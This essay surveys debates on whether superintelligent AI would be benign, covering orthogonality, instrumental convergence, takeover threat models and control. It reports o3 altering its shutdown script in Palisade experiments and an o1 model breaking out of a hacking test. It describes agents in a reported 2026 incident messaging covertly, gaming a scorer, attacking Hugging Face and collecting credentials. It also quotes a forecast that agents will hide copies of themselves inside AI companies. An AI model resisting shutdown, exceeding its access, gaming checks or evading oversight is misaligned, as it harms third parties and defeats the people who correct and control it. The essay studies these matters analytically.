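Bostrom's main reason is that an agent can search for good plans whatever its goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score a chess program gives to positions, the program looks just as far ahead for ways to lose. AIXI's definition likewise works with any reward signal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong starts from AIXI to argue that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, then extends the claim to physically possible agents.

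The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. An agent whose final goal is to be stupid won't stay superintelligent for long. Other exceptions depend on the agent's surroundings. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's program. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

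*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, collects cases like this. They count against the strong thesis that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, but not against the weak thesis that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Optimists can't take much comfort from these cases, because the new goal is whatever the captor wants.

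The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, but people often take it to be about which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for wording that can suggest a very intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. Someone can paint a car any color without affecting the engine, but most cars are white, black or grey because buyers prefer those colors. Similarly, developers' choices may make some goals far more common than others.

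*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good point about organisms, but the values that come with a wolf's intelligence don't include the welfare of deer. The argument also leaves open which values would come with an intelligence trained by developers.

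In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung finds some support for the thesis in how developers train AI. He points out that in reinforcement learning a system learns to maximize a score that its developers specify, and that the method works for many different scores. Some video game programs have become highly skilled at meaningless behavior, such as moving in circles forever to collect points. As Turner's reservations suggest, the trained system's goal may not be to maximize the score. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to do a wide range of real-world tasks no matter which score it was trained to maximize. If only certain scores produce such general ability, then ability would limit the possible goals.

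### Knowing what people meant

In one well-known scenario, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that such an AI is logically incoherent and would most likely detect the incoherence in its design and change itself to be more stable, and probably safer. In a version published by the IEET, a technology think tank, he also objects to the "hijacking" of definitions of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he found it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

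Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, replied to Loosemore in the 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He accepted that a superintelligence would know what its programmers meant, but argued that they have to give it a goal before it is superintelligent. If they describe that goal badly, the AI will pursue it as described, and by the time it understands their mistake, it will have no reason to correct it.

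The disagreement is over what the AI's design is incoherent *with*. The dopamine plan conflicts with what the programmers intended, but not with the goal of maximizing dopamine. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to more descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception. But if an AI's goal is to do what its programmers intended, Loosemore is right that it would want to repair the mismatch.

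Bensinger's argument applies to programmers who write a goal by hand before the machine understands anything. Developers of language models usually work in the other order. A network first learns a great deal about what people mean, and the developers then train it to act on instructions. They can therefore rely on its understanding when they shape its goals, which makes the hopeful conclusion more plausible for these systems. But the hope depends on the training, because the same understanding would help a system trained to deceive people.

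### Finding out what is right

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for catastrophic risk from AI as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

From these premises, people conclude that superintelligent AI might drive humanity extinct. The philosophers Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that the two readings differ. The first premise needs general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

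They then try using one meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone who had grown up counting grains of sand could decide it was a waste of time. The first premise looks doubtful if both are about instrumental intelligence, because a superhuman Go program, like an ordinary chess engine, plans only within its game and isn't a danger to anyone.

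Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter. An AI would have to be more like the general to escape human control, and they ask why it would then not reflect on its own goals too. In their example, people who worry about AI expect a vastly improved AlphaGo to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Killing all humans has negative utility". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow one thought and exclude the other.

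Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the AI could have both thoughts, but he distinguishes being able to consider a claim from believing it. More intelligence makes some claims harder to believe, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and the AI wins equally often whether or not it kills all humans, then the claim that killing them has negative utility is false, and a good reasoner will reject it. If it means breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the AI can accept the claim without caring about it.

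He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose the paperclip maximizer considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal leads to a trillion paperclips and switching leads to a million, it keeps its goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to maximize paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible. His reply resembles the optimist's claim that a cruel machine was not truly intelligent, since in both cases a definition settles the question.

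People sometimes change their deepest goals, and they are the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study. Häggström suggests that this flexibility comes from confusion about what we want. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Neither suggestion proves that an AI's goals would be fixed, but if they did change, the changes might not be improvements.

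Aaronson thinks that learning tends to improve people. According to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023), he argues that someone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't see education as a way to make people morally better. Dung also reports Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is some evidence about people, but most people already care about others to some degree, and learning may mainly help them act on that concern. An AI that lacked the concern might not change in the same way.

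The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest proposal, which Dung also discusses. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other, so developers couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other. This would make a moral superintelligence likely but not inevitable. Dung replies, correctly, that being able to recognize ethical facts is different from being motivated to act on them. But Railton's proposal is partly about which traits tend to develop together, and only studies of real learning systems can show whether the motive usually comes with the ability.

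### Whether moral truth would motivate a machine

Häggström identifies three claims that would together defeat his argument: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Philosophers dispute these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, which links moral judgment to motivation. If the answers were independent, about 27% would hold both views. Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. These figures measure how many specialists hold the views, not how likely the views are to be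 true.

Dung argues that even a strong version of internalism wouldn't help. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics but feel no pull to behave well. Internalists accept that such people exist, but say the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgments. They can say the same about an AI that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Bostrom makes a related point in a passage that appears in *The domain of orthogonality*. Even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at achieving its goals yet lack whatever such understanding requires.

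A machine that followed moral truth might not be safe for us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world where the right thing to do is create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have reason to rearrange all matter, including our bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and using almost all the other galaxies for pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse it. They claim only that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, and they accept that less general AI could do great damage.

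### Being interesting to a curious machine

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would probably favor humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has predicted that superintelligent machines will be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilization, at least for a while.

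Schmidhuber's work on curiosity in machines helps to explain the qualification. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts his idea that an agent should get a reward for improving its predictions:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Suppose an agent's error on a record of human behavior falls from 100 to 80 as it learns. Its reward is 20, the size of the drop. If the next round of learning lowers the error on the same record only to 79, its reward is 1. It gets nothing for watching random noise, which it can't learn to predict, or anything it already predicts perfectly. People would therefore interest such an agent only while it was still learning from them.

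Csaky adds that curiosity depends on ability. Someone who lived a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about a modern branch of mathematics like differential topology. So we can't assume that a superintelligence would be curious about the things that interest us. Curiosity, like other goals, also gives an agent a reason to get more resources, such as sensors and computing power, if a shortage of them limits its learning.

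Defenders can reply that a living civilization keeps producing new things to learn, so an AI would never finish studying it. This is a reason to keep some people, but we can infer little from it about how many or in what conditions. An entomologist who loves beetles may kill and pin thousands of them, and experimenters often learn more by interfering with animals than by leaving them alone.

### When trade stops protecting the weaker party

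The economist David Ricardo showed in the 19th century that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce either 1 design or 2 repairs. In the time one repair takes, the AI could make 5 designs, but the person could make only half a design. They agree to trade 3 designs for each repair. In eight hours the person makes 16 repairs and trades them for 48 designs, compared with the 8 designs they could have made alone. The AI would have given up 80 designs to make those repairs itself, so it gains 32.

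Now suppose the person lives on land whose sunlight could run the AI for another six minutes a day. The AI could make 10 designs in that time, but it gains 32 a day from trade with the person, so it does better by trading. Then the AI becomes ten times faster at both designing and repairing. It still gives up 5 designs for each repair it does, so it still gains 32 designs a day from trade. But it could now make 100 designs in the extra six minutes, so it does better by taking the land.

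At this price, trade protects the person until the AI reaches 3.2 times its original speed. Cutting the price helps, but once the AI reaches eight times its original speed, it can make 16 repairs in six minutes, as many as the person makes in a day, and nothing the person offers is worth as much as the land. This assumes that the AI loses nothing by taking the land. If it expects a fight, or expects other traders to stop dealing with it, the person is safe for longer.

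In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's result assumes each party goes on existing whether or not they trade, and that it doesn't show Earth could produce more with its sunlight than a superintelligence could. He notes that horses still went to glue factories after cars appeared, because their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

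Yudkowsky is answering people who say that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose very little energy by sparing it. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction. Arnault could easily afford it, but people can't get $77 from him just by pointing that out.

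Defenders can reply that sparing us would take so little sunlight that even slight concern for people would be enough. If the AI valued our survival at more than one part in two billion of everything else it could do with the sunlight, it would leave a gap in its collectors. Yudkowsky agrees that our survival depends on whether the AI wants to spare us. He adds that an AI that did want to wouldn't need a large solar system, because 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The size of the solar system therefore supports the hopeful conclusion only alongside a separate argument that the AI cares a little.

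His own conclusion requires at least one superintelligence that wants nearly all the sunlight. His simplest reason to expect one is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. This, like Gwern's argument about competition, is a good reason to think companies want AIs that work hard on their tasks, but such an AI may still have no use for a whole star.

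### Norms among powerful agents

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether a superintelligence would have to take account of something more powerful than itself. He uses "cosmic host" to mean any beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, other superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

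Its members might share norms because they developed similar preferences as they matured, or because they dealt with each other directly. They might also cooperate without ever meeting, by predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms require and why it should follow them.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to follow the norms if doing so serves its own interests. If the reasons for following them are moral, it may comply only if it already has moral motives. He therefore argues that people have reason to build a superintelligence that respects the norms, which would be unnecessary if every superintelligence did so automatically. Dung similarly distinguishes between knowing what is right and caring about it.

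Even a self-interested reason to follow norms may weaken as an agent learns more. For example, an AI may behave well only while it can't rule out that it is being tested. Bostrom makes this point about human civilization, whose later, better-informed stages may lose some reasons to follow norms because those reasons depended on uncertainty.

The norms might not favor people either. Bostrom considers a host whose members mostly came from failed attempts to align AI. If such failures usually produced the same goal, the host might prefer that our attempt fail too. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, argues that his proposal rests on assumptions about what motivates advanced AI, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether such different minds would think alike.

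### Holding both sides to one standard

Optimists and pessimists both need a premise about motivation. Someone who answers Loosemore by saying that the AI would know what we meant but not care can't also argue that knowing when a test is over is enough to make an AI misbehave. Both sides also need to say what happens when an agent reflects on its goals. For their arguments to work, Häggström's paperclip maximizer has to keep its goal, and a machine that discovers morality has to change its goal in the right direction.

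If almost any goal could survive reflection, developers could build a superintelligence with almost any goal, whereas if only the morally correct goal could survive, they would have no choice of goal. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a possibility between these two, in which a small number of goals are stable and the one an AI ends up with depends on where it started. Developers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good results.

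The orthogonality thesis, if true, refutes the claim that every superintelligence would be kind. It also refutes the claim that every one would be hostile, because it allows for a superintelligence whose final goal is human flourishing. Showing that precautions are unnecessary requires showing that nearly every system anyone builds would be safe, whereas a serious chance of one dangerous system is enough to justify them. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if moral truth had no effect on machines. A 20% chance that moral truth would make them safe lowers that risk only to 8%. But someone who says that catastrophe is nearly certain needs evidence about which goals developers are likely to produce, and the orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible.

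A different standard is to accept only conclusions that hold for a wide range of goals. Arguments from understanding, morality and curiosity don't meet this standard, because they work only if the AI already cares about what we meant, what is right or what is interesting. Instrumental convergence meets it, at least in its milder forms. So does the argument that the agent would trade and follow norms that serve its own interests, because an agent with almost any goal can gain from cooperating with others who have something to offer or could punish it.

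The surviving arguments for cooperating with people get weaker as the AI gets further ahead of them, although those for cooperating with equally powerful agents don't necessarily. In the example with the plot of land, when the AI became ten times faster, the person's work was worth the same to it as before, but the land was worth ten times as much. A wider gap in capability also makes it harder for the weaker party to retaliate.

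## Where the argument starts to apply to real AI systems

Every real AI system is a bounded agent, and even a Go program that beats every professional can lose to a trick with a ring of stones. Critics can fairly ask why arguments about superintelligences or ideal agents should apply to such systems. Defenders answer that most of their conclusions require only a few particular abilities, not perfection, and that a system can acquire these while it is still bad at many other things.

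### Abilities that come before perfection

Suppose an AI agent has to copy a set of files, which will take 20 minutes, and a notice appears that the computer will restart in 10. Even an agent that plays Go badly could read the notice, compare the two numbers to see that the restart will ruin the job, and find the command that postpones the restart.

Arbital gives two conditions for an AI to resist an off-switch, awareness of the wider situation and planning across many domains. It classes both as absolute thresholds, because whether an AI has crossed them doesn't depend on how well people do the same thing. Efficiency is a relative threshold, since it compares the AI with people. An efficient AI would see why staying on helps, because people can see it, but a much weaker AI might see it too. KataGo's blind spot is therefore no reason to doubt that a language model could understand an off-switch.

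The agent in the example, like the translation service that can only return text, is limited by the actions available to it. It can't postpone the restart if "copy" is its only command.

Arbital also suggests that an AI may roughly understand its situation before it has detailed skills. For example, it might know little about internet security but understand that its programmers can change its goals. It would then have a reason to resist its programmers before it had any chance of succeeding.

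### Three levels

"Sufficiently capable" can therefore refer to at least three different levels.

- The danger level is where a system becomes able to do severe harm.
- The prediction level is where limit arguments become a reliable guide to what the system will do.
- The loss-of-control level is where people can no longer correct the system or switch it off.

A system can be above one of these thresholds and below the others. A self-driving truck can kill people, but nobody would predict its route from a general argument about capable agents, and its owner can switch it off. We can reliably predict that a chess program will beat us, but it is harmless.

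The order in which AI systems reach the levels makes a large difference.

| Order, from lowest to highest | What follows |
|---|---|
| Prediction, danger, loss of control | The predicted behavior appears in systems too weak to do much harm, so people can study it and test remedies |
| Danger, prediction, loss of control | The first serious accidents come from systems that limit arguments don't describe well, but people can still correct the predicted behavior when it appears |
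| Danger, loss of control, prediction | People lose control of a system that limit arguments don't describe well, so they need to know how its developers trained it and what it can reach |
| All three together | Weaker systems give little warning, so people have to rely mostly on theory |

The table leaves out sequences in which people lose control of a system before it becomes dangerous, because a capable system that nobody can stop is probably already dangerous. It also simplifies capability to a single number.

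Each conclusion has its own prediction level, which is lower for "the agent will notice the off-switch" than for "none of its operators' plans will work". The loss-of-control level also depends on what people do, rising if they monitor a system closely and falling if they give it their passwords.

### Before and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-known recent case for expecting catastrophe. The book restricts its claim to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so it is not a pure limit argument, though its title sounds like one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, since training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. They compare the result to human tastes. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet humans enjoy artificial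 sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect training to produce goals related just as indirectly to what developers wanted.

One of their examples of goal-directed behavior involves o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the program, and made it output the answer. o1 was far from an ideal agent, but it still looked for a way around an obstacle its testers hadn't foreseen.

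Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it must never try because it would succeed. They therefore treat the level at which AI becomes dangerous and the level at which people lose control of it as practically the same, and doubt that a method that worked below that level will keep working above it.

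Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected in her review, *More Was Possible*, that this gap depends on a very rapid jump in capability, which the book hardly argues for. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that there would still be a first system able to take over even if progress were gradual. He is right, but the speed affects how much people can learn from testing earlier systems. If the first dangerous system is at capability level 81, tests of a system at level 79 are probably more informative than tests that stopped at level 40.

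The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related criticism and questioned the comparison with evolution. Evolution had no way to prepare humans for artificial sweeteners, but developers can choose the training data and test a model in unusual situations before releasing it. He added that an imperfectly aligned AI need not want a catastrophe. Defenders of the argument can answer that developers can't test the most important situation, in which the AI really could take over.

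### Christiano and the middle of the range

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives more weight than Yudkowsky does to systems that can do a great deal but can't yet overpower people. He accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that dangerous ones could exist soon without any warning that convinces everyone. He also accepts that people must get alignment right the first time it really matters, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then.

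Christiano expects that before any AI can overwhelm people with some exotic technology, weaker systems will either have done harm in more ordinary ways or have greatly sped up research, including alignment research. In terms of the levels, he expects a useful interval between danger and loss of control.

How long people can use AI's help with safety research before losing control depends on the rate of progress. Suppose AI systems can do useful safety research from capability level 50, and people lose control at level 70. If capability rises by 2 levels a month, people have ten months to use that help. If the systems also speed up their own development to 10 levels a month, people have two months. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the dispute was mostly about how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't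 yet much more competent than people.

### Testing ideas on familiar things

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, and his case relied on general concepts such as recursive self-improvement. In a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson replied that new abstractions are very easy to invent, and that we find out whether they are useful by trying them on things we know well. He preferred to reason about unfamiliar things using ideas, such as those from the economics of growth, that had already worked on familiar ones.

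Yudkowsky answered that a growth curve is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same, and that machines smarter than people would change the process. This reply is reasonable, because nobody had tried growth economics on such machines either. But Hanson's standard is useful. In 2008 nobody could observe what an AI with a broad understanding of its situation does when somebody is about to shut it down, but now researchers can.

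The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends combining several starting points, which he calls anchors. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) adds thought experiments about ideal optimizers to the two more familiar anchors, current systems and humans. Current systems can be a misleading guide to larger ones, which often acquire abilities that nobody designed. Researchers can sometimes anticipate these changes through thought experiments.

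A companion post, *Anchor weights for ML*, gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems in general 3, thought experiments 2, and humans only 0.3 because they are a single example. A commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* disagreed, arguing that a thinking machine belongs to a class containing humans and almost nothing else.

Suppose we estimate a 5% chance that the next model will hide something from its testers based on current systems, and a 90% chance based on reasoning about an ideal optimizer. If we use only these two anchors, Steinhardt's weights give about 33%. The reverse weights, which he also considers defensible, give about 62%. He thinks many people implicitly use ratios of 5 to 1 or 1 to 5, which give 19% and 76%, and he considers neither defensible. The method leaves a wide range of answers, so its main use is to discourage people from relying on only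 one kind of evidence.

### Amodei's hidden assumptions

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* criticizes a common argument that AI models will seek power. According to this argument, developers train a model to achieve many goals in many environments, and gaining power helps in most of them, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power and applies it to the real world. Amodei objects that people treat this as proof when it is only "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that "masks many hidden assumptions".

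He focuses on the assumption that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and chooses every action for its consequences. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex than that. A model picks up a vast range of humanlike motivations from the text it learns from, and later training mostly selects among them. That training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from its goal. The agent with a strict rule against entering the hub is a simple example.

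The argument Amodei describes at least includes a claim about training. His objection is stronger against a pure limit argument, which relies only on capability. A defender can reply that instrumental convergence describes markets, games and computer security well, and that current models may not be capable enough for the prediction to apply. But then the defender should say how capable a model must be before it does, because otherwise no observation could count against the argument. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, rejected the accusation that he was attacking a strawman.

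Amodei accepts a more moderate argument for concern. Models already develop strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. For example, an AI might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk, though he doesn't think first principles show that it is inevitable or even probable.

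The AI that worries Amodei is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. This system would be far more capable than any person but well short of an ideal agent. Amodei notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. If this continues, the assumption he criticizes may become more accurate.

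### Experiments with shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a test much like the example with the files. They report it in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Partway through a series of easy math problems, a model saw a warning that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could read and change the shutdown script.

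In early tests, OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't say to allow it. When they did, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always obeyed that instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was responding to conflicting instructions, because Palisade's researchers had told it both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told o3 that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. This is good evidence for their explanation, since an agent that cared above all about finishing would have no reason to respect the new priority. Palisade's researchers then tested more models and reported that some, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to. The wording of the prompt made a large difference,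 and models resisted more when it said they would never run again.

These experiments show that models far from ideal were able to understand the warning, find the script and change it without anyone suggesting that they should. They are much weaker evidence about the models' goals, because training on math and programming could produce a simple habit of removing obstacles. The models that allowed the shutdown are evidence that awareness and planning aren't enough to make a model resist. Defenders of the argument can answer that these models put their instructions first, but they do so because of their training, not their capability.

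Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute urged caution about this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for better control conditions and fewer words that imply humanlike motives.

### The Hugging Face incident

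The most serious evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

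Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

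The agents knew they were in a test, read about its design and reasoned about how it would score them. But they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and the work gained them nothing. They had much of the situational awareness that Arbital describes, but they were still wrong about a fact they couldn't observe.

**Resource-seeking.** According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's thesis predicts this kind of behavior, which appeared here in systems far below superintelligence. According to Arbital, if people block one strategy, a strong planner will tend to find a similar one that is still open. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the service the agents had used to communicate.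 By July 8, agents in new test runs had found another route.

Training may explain some of this without any general argument about capability. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one training run, and that the run reinforced them. It also believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from training in which agents were supposed to work together. The training explanation and the general argument can both be true. Developers reinforce a behavior because it gets results, and it gets results because access is useful for many tasks.

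The incident fits poorly with the picture of an agent that maximizes its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. This is the opposite of self-preservation, at least for the individual agent. A defender of the argument can say that these agents were pursuing a goal they shared with the group, but nobody could have worked out that goal from how capable they were.

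Some agents recognized that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while many recognized that it was outside their task and joined anyway. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined, but those who joined were well under a tenth of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. We can't tell how many of the others would have refused, because most never found the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer.

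The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze the records. They didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents they were studying would have done worse things in other circumstances. Answers to those questions would help most in deciding between the explanations.

The incident also bears on the order of the levels, because the agents damaged another company and so had reached the danger level in at least a limited sense. OpenAI did not stop them until July 19 and 20, about a week after the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test it designed afterward, the instructions and software around its public product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Safeguards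 can therefore greatly change what the same model does, as long as the developer uses them.

Cotra gives a much more alarming personal assessment in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company within another six months. From there, they might gradually gain control of the company's security and the models it builds next. She notes that the agents in the incident weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and that later ones might.

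Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Cotra forecasts that the first kind will soon lead to the second. She is extrapolating from two points six months apart, and the trend could slow down or developers could interrupt it. But her forecast is based on how real agents behaved and how quickly that changed, so people can check it within months, unlike the abstractions Hanson criticized in 2008.
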